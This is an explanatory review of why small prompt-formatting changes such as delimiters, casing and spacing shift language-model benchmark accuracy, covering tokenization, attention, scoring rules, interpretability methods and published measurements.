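# Why small changes in prompt formatting cause large accuracy swings in language models: the proposed mechanisms and how much they explain

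## What a prompt format is and how a transformer reads it

A language model takes a text called the prompt and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers test these models by writing exam questions as prompts and counting the correct answers. Almost every test prompt also has a format, made up of characters that are not part of the question, such as line breaks, colons, capital letters, or a word like "Answer" before the place where the answer belongs. Test scores can depend heavily on the format. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that changing the character between the solved examples can move a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by 23 percent in either direction. The proposed explanations all start from how a transformer, the type of neural network behind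 most current language models, turns characters into an answer.

### The parts of a prompt

A small news-classification prompt will serve as the running example:

```
Article: The airline cut its profit forecast.
Answer: Business

Article: The striker scored twice in the final.
Answer: Sports

Article: The central bank raised interest rates.
Answer:
```

This is a few-shot prompt, which shows solved examples before the question. The third article is the question, and the correct continuation is "Business". "Article" and "Answer" are field markers, which name the text that follows them. A blank line is the delimiter between examples, and a single line break separates the fields within an example. The answers in the solved examples, "Business" and "Sports", are label words.

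Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) defined a grammar for prompt formats in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. Each field consists of a descriptor (such as "Article"), a separator (such as a colon and a space) and a slot for the text, and another string joins one field to the next. Two formats count as equivalent if they share the same structure and descriptors. They may differ in the separator, the joining string, the casing of the descriptor and, where a prompt lists options, the numbering, so "(A)" can become "[I]" or "1.". The grammar deliberately excludes paraphrase because, if "Story" replaced "Article", a drop in accuracy might come from the new word's meaning.

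### From characters to tokens

A transformer operates on tokens rather than letters. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number. Most tokenizers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the procedure on the string "aaabdaaabac". The most frequent neighboring pair is "aa", so the algorithm replaces it with a new symbol, Z. It then replaces "ab" with Y and "ZY" with X, which shortens the string from eleven symbols to five, "XdXac". On a large body of text, the same procedure produces entries for common words and fragments, about 50,000 in OpenAI's GPT-2 and 100,000 in GPT-4.

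Before any merging, the tokenizer splits the text by a fixed rule, and merges never cross the resulting pieces. GPT-2's rule keeps letters together with one space in front of them, does the same for digits and for punctuation, and treats leftover spaces and line breaks separately. Applied to the end of the first example, with ␣ marking a space, it gives:

| Change | Text | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answer: Business | `Answer` `:` `␣Business` |
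| Space dropped | Answer:Business | `Answer` `:` `Business` |
| Space added | Answer : Business | `Answer` `␣:` `␣Business` |
| Colon dropped | Answer Business | `Answer` `␣Business` |
| Capitals | ANSWER: Business | `ANSWER` `:` `␣Business` |

All five rows read the same to a person, but the model receives a different sequence of numbers for each. Template tokens are the tokens that come from the layout rather than from the articles or labels. Changing one can also change the tokens next to it. GPT-4's splitting rule groups punctuation with a following line break, so moving "Answer" onto the same line as the article may change the token for the article's final period. The same rule splits "Answer:Business", written without a space, into `Answer` and `:Business`, so the label word is no longer a separate piece when merging begins.

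A tokenizer's vocabulary doesn't mark different forms of a word as related. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* notes that an encoding can represent "red", "Red" and " red" differently. In *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*, Land and Meister (2026) found that one word can have six entries in GPT-4's tokenizer, covering lower, title and upper case, each with and without a leading space. Each entry has its own trained parameters. The tokenizer stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, and these appear in 4.2 forms on average. Sometimes the forms share no pieces. For example, "together" is a single token after a space but splits into "to" and "gether" without one. When Land and Meister trained small models on a vocabulary that gives whole words a single form, prediction of ordinary text improved by up to 1 percent in English and somewhat more in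 Russian, and did not change significantly in Korean. Duplicate forms therefore make prediction of running text only modestly worse, and this effect alone seems unlikely to explain accuracy swings of tens of points.

Adding a space to the end of a prompt can change a model's predictions sharply because of tokenization, an effect researchers understand well. In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the", and the model assigned a probability of 0.98 to " one", the next word of the proverb. When they added a space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 5×10⁻⁷, and the most likely continuation became "ills of the world are seen". In the training text, the space before a word had almost always been part of that word's token, so a separate space token was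 evidence that "one" would not follow. A known fix is to drop the prompt's last token and allow only next tokens that begin with the dropped characters. This restores the proverb, which shows that the failure came from where the prompt's last token ended. But Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, point out that English prompts can generally avoid the problem by ending with a complete word and no space, because tokens carry leading spaces and not trailing ones. A benchmark prompt that ends at "Answer:", with the label expected after a space, avoids this problem, so if its accuracy still depends on colons and capitals earlier in the prompt, something else is the cause.

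### Attention, hidden states and logits

Each token number selects one row of an embedding table. The row is a list of trained numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B). The token's hidden state, a vector that the transformer updates at every layer, starts as this row. Within a layer, a feed-forward network processes each token separately, and attention moves information from one token to another.

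Attention happens in parallel units called heads. In each head, trained matrices turn every hidden state into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens up to and including that token, converts the results into shares, and adds up the values in proportion to those shares. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for all tokens at once:

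$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a query or key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training works. For a single token i, with s_ij the scaled score between its query and the key of token j, the softmax is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{s_{im}}}$$

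and a_ij is the attention weight of token i on token j. The weights of one token sum to one, so any additional token takes a share away from the others. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now insert a separator that also scores 2. The first token's weight drops to 0.40, although nothing about that token has changed. An extra character also moves every later token one position along.

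After several layers, a token's hidden state holds much more than the token's identity. For example, the hidden state of the colon after the first "Answer" can contain information about the whole airline article. Some researchers think such positions work as anchor tokens, which collect information that later tokens use.

Few-shot prompts rely on repetition, and one known circuit continues repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of attention heads that raise the probability of token B when token A appears, if A came before B earlier in the text. The first head copies into each token information about the token before it. The second, the induction head, uses this information to find the token that followed A last time and copies it forward. In the news prompt, the last token is a colon, and earlier colons preceded the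 first words of the articles as well as " Business" and " Sports", so literal copying can't classify the third article. Olsson and colleagues propose that large models have a looser version that also matches similar tokens and could pair a story about interest rates with one about profits. They have causal evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in small attention-only models, but they rate their evidence for this in large models as medium and correlational.

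The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. It multiplies that hidden state by a final matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The answer margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. Formatting affects both the hidden state and which vocabulary entry represents the answer. After "Answer:" the next token should be `␣Business`, but after "Answer:" and a line break it should be `Business`, which has a separate logit.

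### Two ways of scoring an answer

Under probability ranking, the evaluator fixes a list of valid answers and marks the question correct if the right one gets the highest probability among them. An answer may span several tokens, so its score is a sum. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, write it, for an answer a and a prompt x, as

$$\ell(a)=\sum_{j}\log P(a^{j}\mid x,a^{<j})$$

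where aʲ is the answer's j-th token. Every further token lowers the sum, so raw scores can favor short answers. Evaluators sometimes divide by the number of characters, or subtract the log-probability that the model gives the answer without the question, which corrects for answers that are likely whatever the question.

Exact prefix matching marks a question correct if the model's generated text begins with the expected answer. Sclar and colleagues ignore differences in case and spacing, so if the expected answer is "business", " business" would pass but "This story is about business" would fail. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) gives this as a reason to prefer ranking, which needs no parsing of the output. However, ranking hides cases in which the model would not have produced a valid answer. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* illustrates this with a question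 whose options are lettered A to D. The model earns the point because the right letter is more probable than the other three, even though the most likely next token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote".

How much the choice of scoring rule matters depends on the model and the prompt. With five solved examples in the prompt, Hugging Face measured MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA-65B of 0.636 by ranking the letters, 0.637 by comparing generated text, and 0.488 by ranking the full answers (letter plus text). The three prompts also differed by a few words, so scoring may not account for the whole gap. Scoring rules can even disagree about which format is better, so a claim that a format "hurts accuracy" is incomplete without the scoring rule. Sclar and colleagues report such a case in a task that sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised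 accuracy from 0.043 to 0.826 under probability ranking but lowered it from 0.612 to 0.332 under exact prefix matching. Blind guessing among four labels would score about 0.25, so with the colons in place the ranking must have systematically put wrong labels first.

### Three kinds of evidence from inside the model

The simplest evidence comes from attention weights. A researcher runs the same question in two formats and compares, say, how much weight the last token puts on the article in each. This takes little compute and shows where the weights differ, but it doesn't show that the difference changed the answer.

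A large attention weight can have little effect on the logits, because the weight only multiplies a value vector and later layers may barely use that value. Kadem and Zheng review studies in which researchers replaced a model's attention pattern with a very different one and got identical predictions, and others in which heads with high weights were among the least important. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the answer-relevant words in capitals and the rest in lower case. Weight shifted toward the capitals in every non-reasoning language model they tried, but accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Weights and accuracy can also move together without either driving the other, because a new separator changes the tokens, and the tokens determine the weights, the values and the final hidden state.

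In ablation, the researcher blocks part of the model, for example by setting one head's output to zero, and measures how the answers change. The researcher can also block a single route, such as the one from the delimiters to the last token. If accuracy collapses, the model may have depended on the blocked part, but the collapse may also occur because the zeros put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Some researchers reduce this problem, without removing it, by substituting the head's average output over a dataset. If accuracy doesn't change, the head may still contribute to the answers, because other heads can do the same job when it is blocked. For most heads, removing that head alone often leaves the model working.

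Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Suppose the model labels the central-bank article correctly with colons in the prompt and wrongly without them. The researcher stores the hidden states from the good run, starts the bad run, overwrites the state at one layer and one position with its stored counterpart, and lets the computation continue. The usual measure is the share of the answer margin that returns:

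$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{bad}}}{m_{\text{good}}-m_{\text{bad}}}$$

With a margin of 3 in the good run, −1 in the bad run and 2 after patching, recovery is 0.75. A high value shows that the patched state carries enough of the difference between the formats to change the answer, but not which earlier step produced that difference. Patching the last token's state after the final layer always restores the good answer, because that state fully determines the logits, so high recovery there is uninformative. The researcher also has to decide which positions in the two runs correspond, since a prompt without colons has fewer tokens than one with them.

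## How far accuracy moves when only the formatting changes

All the proposed mechanisms try to explain one kind of measurement. An evaluator runs a model on the same questions several times, changes only the format between runs, and compares the scores. The usual summary is the spread, which is the best accuracy minus the worst. For formats p₁ to pₙ with the same meaning, a dataset D, and accuracy m(pᵢ, D) under format pᵢ,

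$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i,D)-\min_i m(p_i,D)$$

The spread between the highest and lowest accuracy can't shrink as the evaluator tries more formats, so a spread from ten formats isn't comparable with one from 320. The spread also depends only on those two values, so a single bad format can make it large on a task where all the others give similar accuracy.

### The first systematic measurement

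Sclar and colleagues introduced this measure together with their grammar, which offers four casings for a descriptor, six numbering styles for a list and six ways to wrap the number. A few rules exclude combinations that people would hardly write, and separators that match in a task's original format have to change together. The grammar would allow this version of the last article in the news prompt:

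```
ARTICLE - The central bank raised interest rates.
ANSWER -
```

Sclar and colleagues chose 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification, from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. For each task, they kept the same solved examples in the same order. They then drew ten formats at random and scored the answers by probability ranking. They tested Falcon-7B and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, both as trained on raw text and after instruction tuning, which is further training on following requests.

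The median spread was 7.5 accuracy points. On a fifth of the tasks, every LLaMA-2 setting had a spread of at least 15 points, and every Falcon setting had a spread of at least 9. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points, which is the paper's headline figure.

Some of the median spread may be noise, because the best and worst of ten scores differ even when the formats are equally good. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 50 percent, one score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and ten independent scores would span about 5 points on average. Every format was tested on the same questions, which reduces this noise, but on some tasks the format may have made no real difference. Noise of this size can't produce spreads of 15 points or more.

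Testing ten formats gives only a lower bound on the spread, since doubling the number would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17 percent of tasks. Running every format on every question takes a lot of compute, so the team used a search that spends most of its runs on the formats that look best or worst so far. With 320 formats and one solved example, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, which is larger than the headline figure. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The team had to score GPT-3.5 by exact prefix matching. On the open models, that method gave larger spreads than ranking the answer options, so the scoring rule is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's smaller spread.

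Sclar and colleagues also measured atomic changes, meaning edits to a single element of the format. These are some of their largest cases under probability ranking, with accuracy in percent:

| Task | Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3 | 82.6 |
| 317 | Add a space after the double colons | 7.6 | 63.8 |
| 904 | Remove the space after the double colons | 41.8 | 61.6 |
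| 322 | Change "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" to lower case | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| 279 | Change "Passage" and "Answer" to capitals | 37.2 | 44.1 |

Task 280 is the stereotype task described earlier. In the other rows, the same kind of edit can have opposite effects on different tasks. Adding a space after the double colon helped on task 317 and removing it helped on task 904, while capitals hurt on task 322 and helped on task 279. But these rows were chosen as illustrations, and most small edits had little effect. Across 30 random atomic changes on each of the 53 tasks, only 11 percent moved accuracy by 5 points or more under ranking, and 24 percent did so under exact prefix matching.

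### One character between the examples

Su and colleagues varied only the delimiter between the solved examples, trying a line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. In the news prompt, an ampersand would give "Answer: Business&Article: The striker scored twice in the final." They tested instruction-tuned models on MMLU, on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and on commonsense-QA (everyday reasoning with five options). Each cell gives the spread in points, with the worst and best accuracy in parentheses:

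| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | Commonsense-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 (33.7–52.0) | 5.8 (41.9–47.7) | 29.1 (22.3–51.4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 (41.5–65.0) | 1.8 (47.0–48.8) | 5.1 (77.6–82.6) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 (30.8–60.2) | 10.5 (59.2–69.7) | 16.4 (65.0–81.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 (64.2–80.2) | 2.6 (67.2–69.8) | 40.0 (35.0–74.9) |

The Qwen figure for MMLU is slightly too low. The full list of scores includes 40.05 percent for the dollar sign, which would make the spread 25.0 points.

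The delimiter's effect on accuracy varies widely between benchmarks, so saying that a model "is sensitive to delimiters" means little without naming the benchmark. Across the same 30 delimiter characters, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy varies by more than 23 points on MMLU and by 1.8 on ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.1-70B is almost as steady on ARC-Challenge but has the largest spread in the table on commonsense-QA.

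Large spreads can also come from very different patterns of scores. On commonsense-QA, Gemma's 16.4-point spread is due to the question mark, and with the other 29 delimiters it scores between 79.0 and 81.4 percent. Llama-3.1-8B exceeds 50 percent only with the exclamation mark and the line break. With the other 28 delimiters it scores between 22.3 and 36.9 percent, where guessing would give 20. An explanation therefore has to cover both why one delimiter lowers Gemma's accuracy and why all but two lower Llama's. The question mark is also the worst delimiter for both Llama models on this benchmark, yet Qwen scores 82.5 percent with it, close to Qwen's best result.

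Su and colleagues write that changing the delimiter can put any model in the lead. On MMLU, when the three smaller models use the same delimiter, Qwen leads with the exclamation mark and Gemma leads with the line break, but Llama-3.1-8B never leads. It comes first only if the other two get worse delimiters than it does. They say they designed their setup for consistency rather than the best scores, so the spreads may be larger than under a pipeline tuned to each model. GPT-4o, the one closed model they tested, had an MMLU spread of 45.6 points, although they scored it by a different method.

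### Cases with little movement

In some experiments, formatting has almost no effect on accuracy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 57 simple tasks, such as giving the antonym of a word or the capital of a country. They used five templates, which marked the input and the answer with "Q:" and "A:", "question:" and "answer:", "A:" and "B:", an arrow, or "input:" and "output:". Some of these templates change the words of the field markers, which the grammar of Sclar and colleagues does not allow. With ten solved examples in the prompt, average accuracy ranged from 76.8 to 77.8 percent across the templates.

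These are averages over tasks, though, and a format that helps one task can hurt another. Sclar and colleagues tested 500 formats on each of 30 tasks and found that accuracy on the median task had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If 57 tasks each varied that much, independently of one another, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and the best and worst of five templates would differ by about 1.2 points. Park and colleagues observed a difference of 1.0, which is about what one would expect even if individual tasks were as sensitive as those in the earlier study. Their result shows that no template was consistently better across tasks, but the template may still have mattered for individual tasks.

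The number of examples probably matters too. Without examples, accuracy with the same five templates ranged from 4.2 to 15.0 percent. On the 28 tasks whose answer appears in the input, it ranged from 5.0 percent with the arrow to 26.9 percent with "question:" and "answer:". The prompts contained no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from the input and layout alone.

Su and colleagues found a second case in which accuracy barely changed. After they further tuned Llama-3.2-3B on a public instruction dataset, its MMLU accuracy stayed between 57.0 and 58.1 percent across all 30 delimiters. They give no scores from before this tuning, so the tuning may have removed the sensitivity, or the model may never have had much.

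Two models can also respond very differently to identical edits. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tests models that answer questions about images, varying the labels of the answer options (capitals, lower case, numbers, Roman numerals) and the punctuation around them. With commas between the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3 stayed between 43.5 and 46.9 percent over all 16 combinations, while that of an older model, LLaVA-1.5, ranged from 1.9 to 35.9 percent. In LLaVA-1.5's worst case, coverage was under 5 percent, which suggests that the model hardly ever gave a usable answer.

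### Measurements on newer models

Most of these figures describe models from 2022 to 2024. Later studies test newer systems, but few of them isolate formatting as cleanly.

Whitespace alone can change accuracy in models that use a tokenizer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares two ways of tokenizing the space before an answer letter, as part of the letter's token or as a separate one. Joining them raised accuracy by up to 11 percent. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the comparison, gained that much on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) varies only the whitespace at the end of the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model with an ordinary tokenizer solved between 0 and 34.15 percent of the programming problems in HumanEval, depending on the ending. It solved almost none when the prompt ended in a space with a line break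 or in a double line break. The accuracy of a model of the same size that reads raw bytes instead of tokens was stable, which supports the view that tokenization causes the sensitivity to prompt endings.

For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, the evidence so far is encouraging but narrow. Dillitzer and colleagues varied letter casing for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, and accuracy stayed within 0.5 points across all casing schemes. They suggest that the reasoning phase turns the input into something more abstract, so that the surface form matters less, but they did not test this directly. Their result covers only two fairly small models and changes in casing, not delimiters.

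The evidence on closed frontier models is mixed. *Brittlebench* (2026) applies several kinds of edits to six benchmarks. In prompts without solved examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 6.5 points on average when individual words changed, comparable to open models, but only 2 to 3 points when padding was added to the prompt. Padding is the closest of these edits to a formatting change. Across all models, it did the most harm in prompts with solved examples, reducing performance by up to 27 percent, but the Claude figures don't cover that setting.

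OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed a larger effect on one task from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests. The task asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports 83 correct answers out of 154 with the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt and 143 with a prompt that has only the rule, the clause and a request for "Yes" or "No", a difference of 39 percentage points. With the few-shot prompt, the model answered "Yes" 98.7 percent of the time, although that was correct for only about half the clauses. The second prompt removes the solved examples, so this isn't a pure formatting change, and the examples' content may have caused the failure. The result does show that a frontier model of 2026 can still fall to near chance on a task it handles well with a different prompt.

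Some related studies vary the requested output format rather than the formatting of the prompt itself. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that asking for JSON, XML, LaTeX or Markdown substantially reduced the performance of six open-weight models, while most recent closed models lost little or nothing. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tests four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks with five output-format requests, padding the prompts to equal length. Sensitivity differed sharply between the models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarizes an earlier comparison of plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. No format was best everywhere, and more capable models were less sensitive to format but still affected by it.

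Together, these results suggest that the strongest current models are less sensitive to formatting than the open models of 2023 and 2024, but they do not show by how much. None of these studies runs the 320-format test or the 30-delimiter test on a 2026 frontier model.

### Regularities that an explanation has to meet

How well a format works on one model only weakly predicts how well it works on another. Sclar and colleagues compared pairs of formats on two models and counted how often the same format did better on both. It did for 57.5 percent of pairs between LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, and for 61.1 percent between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, where chance would give 50. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) ranked 30 templates for each of 19 base models on four classification datasets. Only a few pairs of models shared seven or more of their top ten templates,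 even within a family with the same architecture and training data. These templates also vary the wording around the answer ("Topic: Sports." or "It is about Sports."), so this isn't a test of formatting alone. Still, both results suggest that how good a format is depends on the model. Averaging predictions over five templates raised Falcon-40B's accuracy on film-review sentiment from 79 percent, with a standard deviation of 17 points, to 93 percent, with a deviation of 1. Different templates must therefore lead to errors on partly different questions.

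Single formatting features rarely predict accuracy. Sclar and colleagues scored LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks under 500 random formats each, and tested whether one choice of a feature, such as the separator, does reliably better than another. Under their weaker criterion, two choices differ if the middle halves of their accuracy distributions don't overlap. At least one pair of separators met this criterion on 43 percent of tasks, and at least one pair of numbering styles met it on 45 percent. The figure was 3 percent for casing and zero for the brackets around list numbers. Yet casing can move accuracy by 10 points in a particular prompt, as on task 322, so its effect must depend on the rest of the format. Voronov and colleagues likewise found no component that an evaluator could safely exclude, and found that several poor components can combine into one of the best templates.

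The same dependence appears when edits follow one another. Sclar and colleagues built 300 chains for each of 24 tasks, each chain made of three formats that differ by one edit at a time. Accuracy rose twice or fell twice in 32.4 percent of the chains for multiple-choice tasks and 33.6 percent for the others. This would happen about half the time if each edit added its own fixed amount and successive edits changed different parts of the prompt. It would happen a third of the time if each edit produced a new accuracy at random, which is closer to the observed result. But each score came from only 250 questions, with a standard error of about 3 points, and most single edits move accuracy by less than 5 points. Noise alone could pull the figure toward a third, so the result is weaker evidence for strong interactions than it first appears.

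Accuracy doesn't reliably vary less in larger models. Llama-3.1-70B had a wider spread than the 8B version on commonsense-QA and a slightly narrower one on MMLU. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks. The correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 and was never statistically significant. On film-review sentiment, the spread was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50.0 points for Mistral-7B. The study's prompts differ in wording, instruction order, framing and the presence of examples, so formatting is only one possible cause.

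Adding examples doesn't remove the effect either. Su and colleagues gave models between two and ten solved examples from Banking77, a task of sorting bank customers' messages by intent, with anonymous labels such as "class_00". Llama-3.1-8B could score between 20 and 80 percent depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and the gap persisted as the number of examples grew. Voronov and colleagues found that accuracy tends to improve with more examples, but that adding them can change which templates are best.

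## The view that formatting redirects attention

Su and colleagues attribute their delimiter results to attention. In their account, a good delimiter marks where one solved example ends and the next begins, so attention heads can locate the relevant example. A poor delimiter leaves the boundary unclear, and the same heads spread their weight over the wrong tokens. The prompt still contains the information needed for the answer, but too little of it reaches the last token.

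### Where a delimiter could act in a lookup

They test this on dictionary lookup, a task that lists pairs of keys and values and then asks for the value of one key. The task suits the purpose because the experimenter knows which tokens the model has to attend to. Here is a small made-up case with a line break as the delimiter:

```
kite: 42
lamp: 17
rope: 88
lamp:
```

The right continuation is 17. With a space as the delimiter, the same prompt becomes `kite: 42 lamp: 17 rope: 88 lamp:`.

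Su and colleagues don't trace how the model solves the task. If it relies on the induction heads described earlier, a head in an early layer would add information about "lamp" to the hidden states at "17" and at the final colon. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the colon would match the key vector at "17", and the head would copy 17 into the prediction.

The delimiter would matter at the start of this chain. A line break sets "lamp: 17" apart from the pair before it. With spaces, the text before "17" runs "kite: 42 lamp:", and an early attention head might attach "17" partly to "kite". The state at "17" would then match the question less well.

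The softmax turns the quality of that match into a weight. Suppose the induction head chooses among ten keys, and the target's score is higher than the other nine by d. (Some heads favor whatever came last, but equal scores for the nine keep the arithmetic simple.) The target's weight is

$$w=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+9}$$

With a lead of 3, the target pair gets 0.69 of the attention weight and each of the others gets 0.03. With a lead of 1, the target gets 0.23 and each of the others 0.09, so more than three quarters of what the head copies comes from wrong pairs. The right value still gets more weight than any other single value, and the model may still answer correctly if nothing else in the network favors another value.

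As shown earlier, a delimiter also takes weight from every other token. If nine separators sit between the ten pairs, each scoring 2 above the ordinary keys, and the target's lead stays at 3, the target's weight drops from 0.69 to 0.21. That is still 20 times the weight of any other pair, because a larger denominator shrinks every share by the same factor. A separator that only absorbs attention therefore weakens the retrieved signal but doesn't make the head attend more to a wrong pair than to the target. That would require the scores to change, which happens only if the delimiter has already altered the hidden states from which the head computes its queries and keys.

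### What the lookup experiment measured

Llama-3.1-8B answered between 0 and 95 percent of the lookups correctly, depending on the delimiter. Su and colleagues then tested the line break against the space. For each prompt, they compared the score of the target key's tokens with the average score of the other keys' tokens. The target's score was 25 percent higher with the line break, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (paired t-test, t = 15.59, p < 0.001).

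These "attention scores" come from the feature ablation method in Captum, a software library for explaining model predictions, not from the attention heads themselves. Feature ablation replaces a piece of the input with a neutral stand-in, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It measures how much the answer depends on a token, through all layers and heads together. Tokens exchange information only through attention, so if removing the target key changes the answer, some head must have read it. But feature ablation can't show whether a score rose because heads put more weight on the key or because the same weight now carries something that later layers can use better.

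The measure may also be partly circular. Removing the target key spoils the answer when the model would otherwise find the right value, so the key gets a high score, but removing it changes little when the model is guessing. A delimiter that improves accuracy would therefore tend to raise the target key's score, whatever the reason for the improvement.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because a t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, 15.59 would correspond to an average difference of about half a standard deviation. If the 25 percent were a gain in attention weight, it would raise the weight in the worked example from 0.23 to 0.29, which takes an increase in the lead from 1 to 1.3. That might be enough to flip many answers in a model near its tipping point, but it is much smaller than the jump to 0.69.

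The test covers one model, one task and two delimiters, and Su and colleagues do not report whether the score tracks accuracy across other delimiters. The tokenizer may also split the keys differently after a space than after a line break, so the two conditions may differ in more than how clear the boundary is. Nobody changed the attention weights to see whether accuracy changed with them.

It is also unclear how closely a lookup task resembles the benchmarks with the large spreads. In a lookup, one of the examples contains the answer. In MMLU, the solved questions mainly show what an answer should look like, and usually none is relevant to the question being asked. A poor delimiter might still pull attention away from the question's own text, but the lookup experiment doesn't test that.

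Su and colleagues have another result that bears on unclear boundaries. They added a line to the prompt saying that the examples are multiple-choice questions separated by a given character. If a poor delimiter does harm because the model can't tell where examples end, this line should raise the low scores toward the high ones. The table gives averages and spreads over the 30 delimiters, with the spreads worked out from their full lists of scores:

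| Model and benchmark | Average, line absent | Average, line added | Spread, line absent | Spread, line added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, commonsense-QA | 29.9 | 57.8 | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, commonsense-QA | 52.2 | 77.8 | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 | 76.5 | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 | 63.9 | 25.0 | 15.7 |

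Average accuracy rose in all five cases, but the spread between delimiters shrank clearly in only two. For Llama-3.1-8B on commonsense-QA the spread widened, because the added line raised accuracy to 74.4 percent with the percent sign but only to 28.0 percent with the underscore. The large gains on commonsense-QA may also have come from the new line announcing the type of question, since those prompts apparently had no opening description, while the MMLU prompts already had one. Unclear boundaries probably explain some of the accuracy loss, but a model that has been told the delimiter can still do very badly with some characters.

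### Delimiters that attract attention

*SepSeq* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured attention weights directly, using long lists of numbers, on which language models make many mistakes. It replaced every sixteenth separator with a line break, which left the number of tokens unchanged. In Qwen3-30B, later tokens put much more weight on the line breaks than on ordinary separators, and less on numbers in earlier segments. Average accuracy across ten tasks and nine models rose from 51.6 to about 70 percent, and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 61.0 to 82.7 percent.

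Sun and colleagues offer a proof that a separator with a high score lowers the weight of every token before it by increasing the softmax denominator. But the numbers in the current segment share that denominator, so their weights fall by the same factor. The proof therefore doesn't explain why attention should become more local.

Their experiments also don't show that the shift in attention caused the gains, because line breaks at regular intervals give the model a grid to count with, and all six synthetic tasks ask for a count or a position. Those tasks gained 16 to 48 points. Of the four more practical tasks, two gained 14 and 18 points, and the other two changed by less than half a point. The choice of separator mattered little on the synthetic tasks. A line feed, a carriage return, both together and a backslash all gave between 79.8 and 82.8 percent, a much narrower range than the delimiters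 between examples produced on MMLU.

Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, put the tag `<seg>` after every sentence of a prompt. On DROP, a reading test that requires combining facts from a passage, Qwen2-7B improved from 38.1 to 50.6 percent with no extra training. Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger, gained 1.6 points. They also trained Llama-3-8B further on text containing the tag and measured how much attention weight the last token of each sentence put on it. The tag received far more weight than the average token in the sentence, and clearly more than periods and line breaks.

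This shows that a delimiter can attract strong attention once training has given it a consistent role. It is weaker evidence about an ampersand in a model without such training, although an attention map of the ordinary Qwen2-7B, with four hash signs as the tag, shows a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues also ran a useful control for position. Inserting the same number of tags at random places helped a little, and inserting them at sentence boundaries helped considerably more, as expected if delimiters work by marking where units end.

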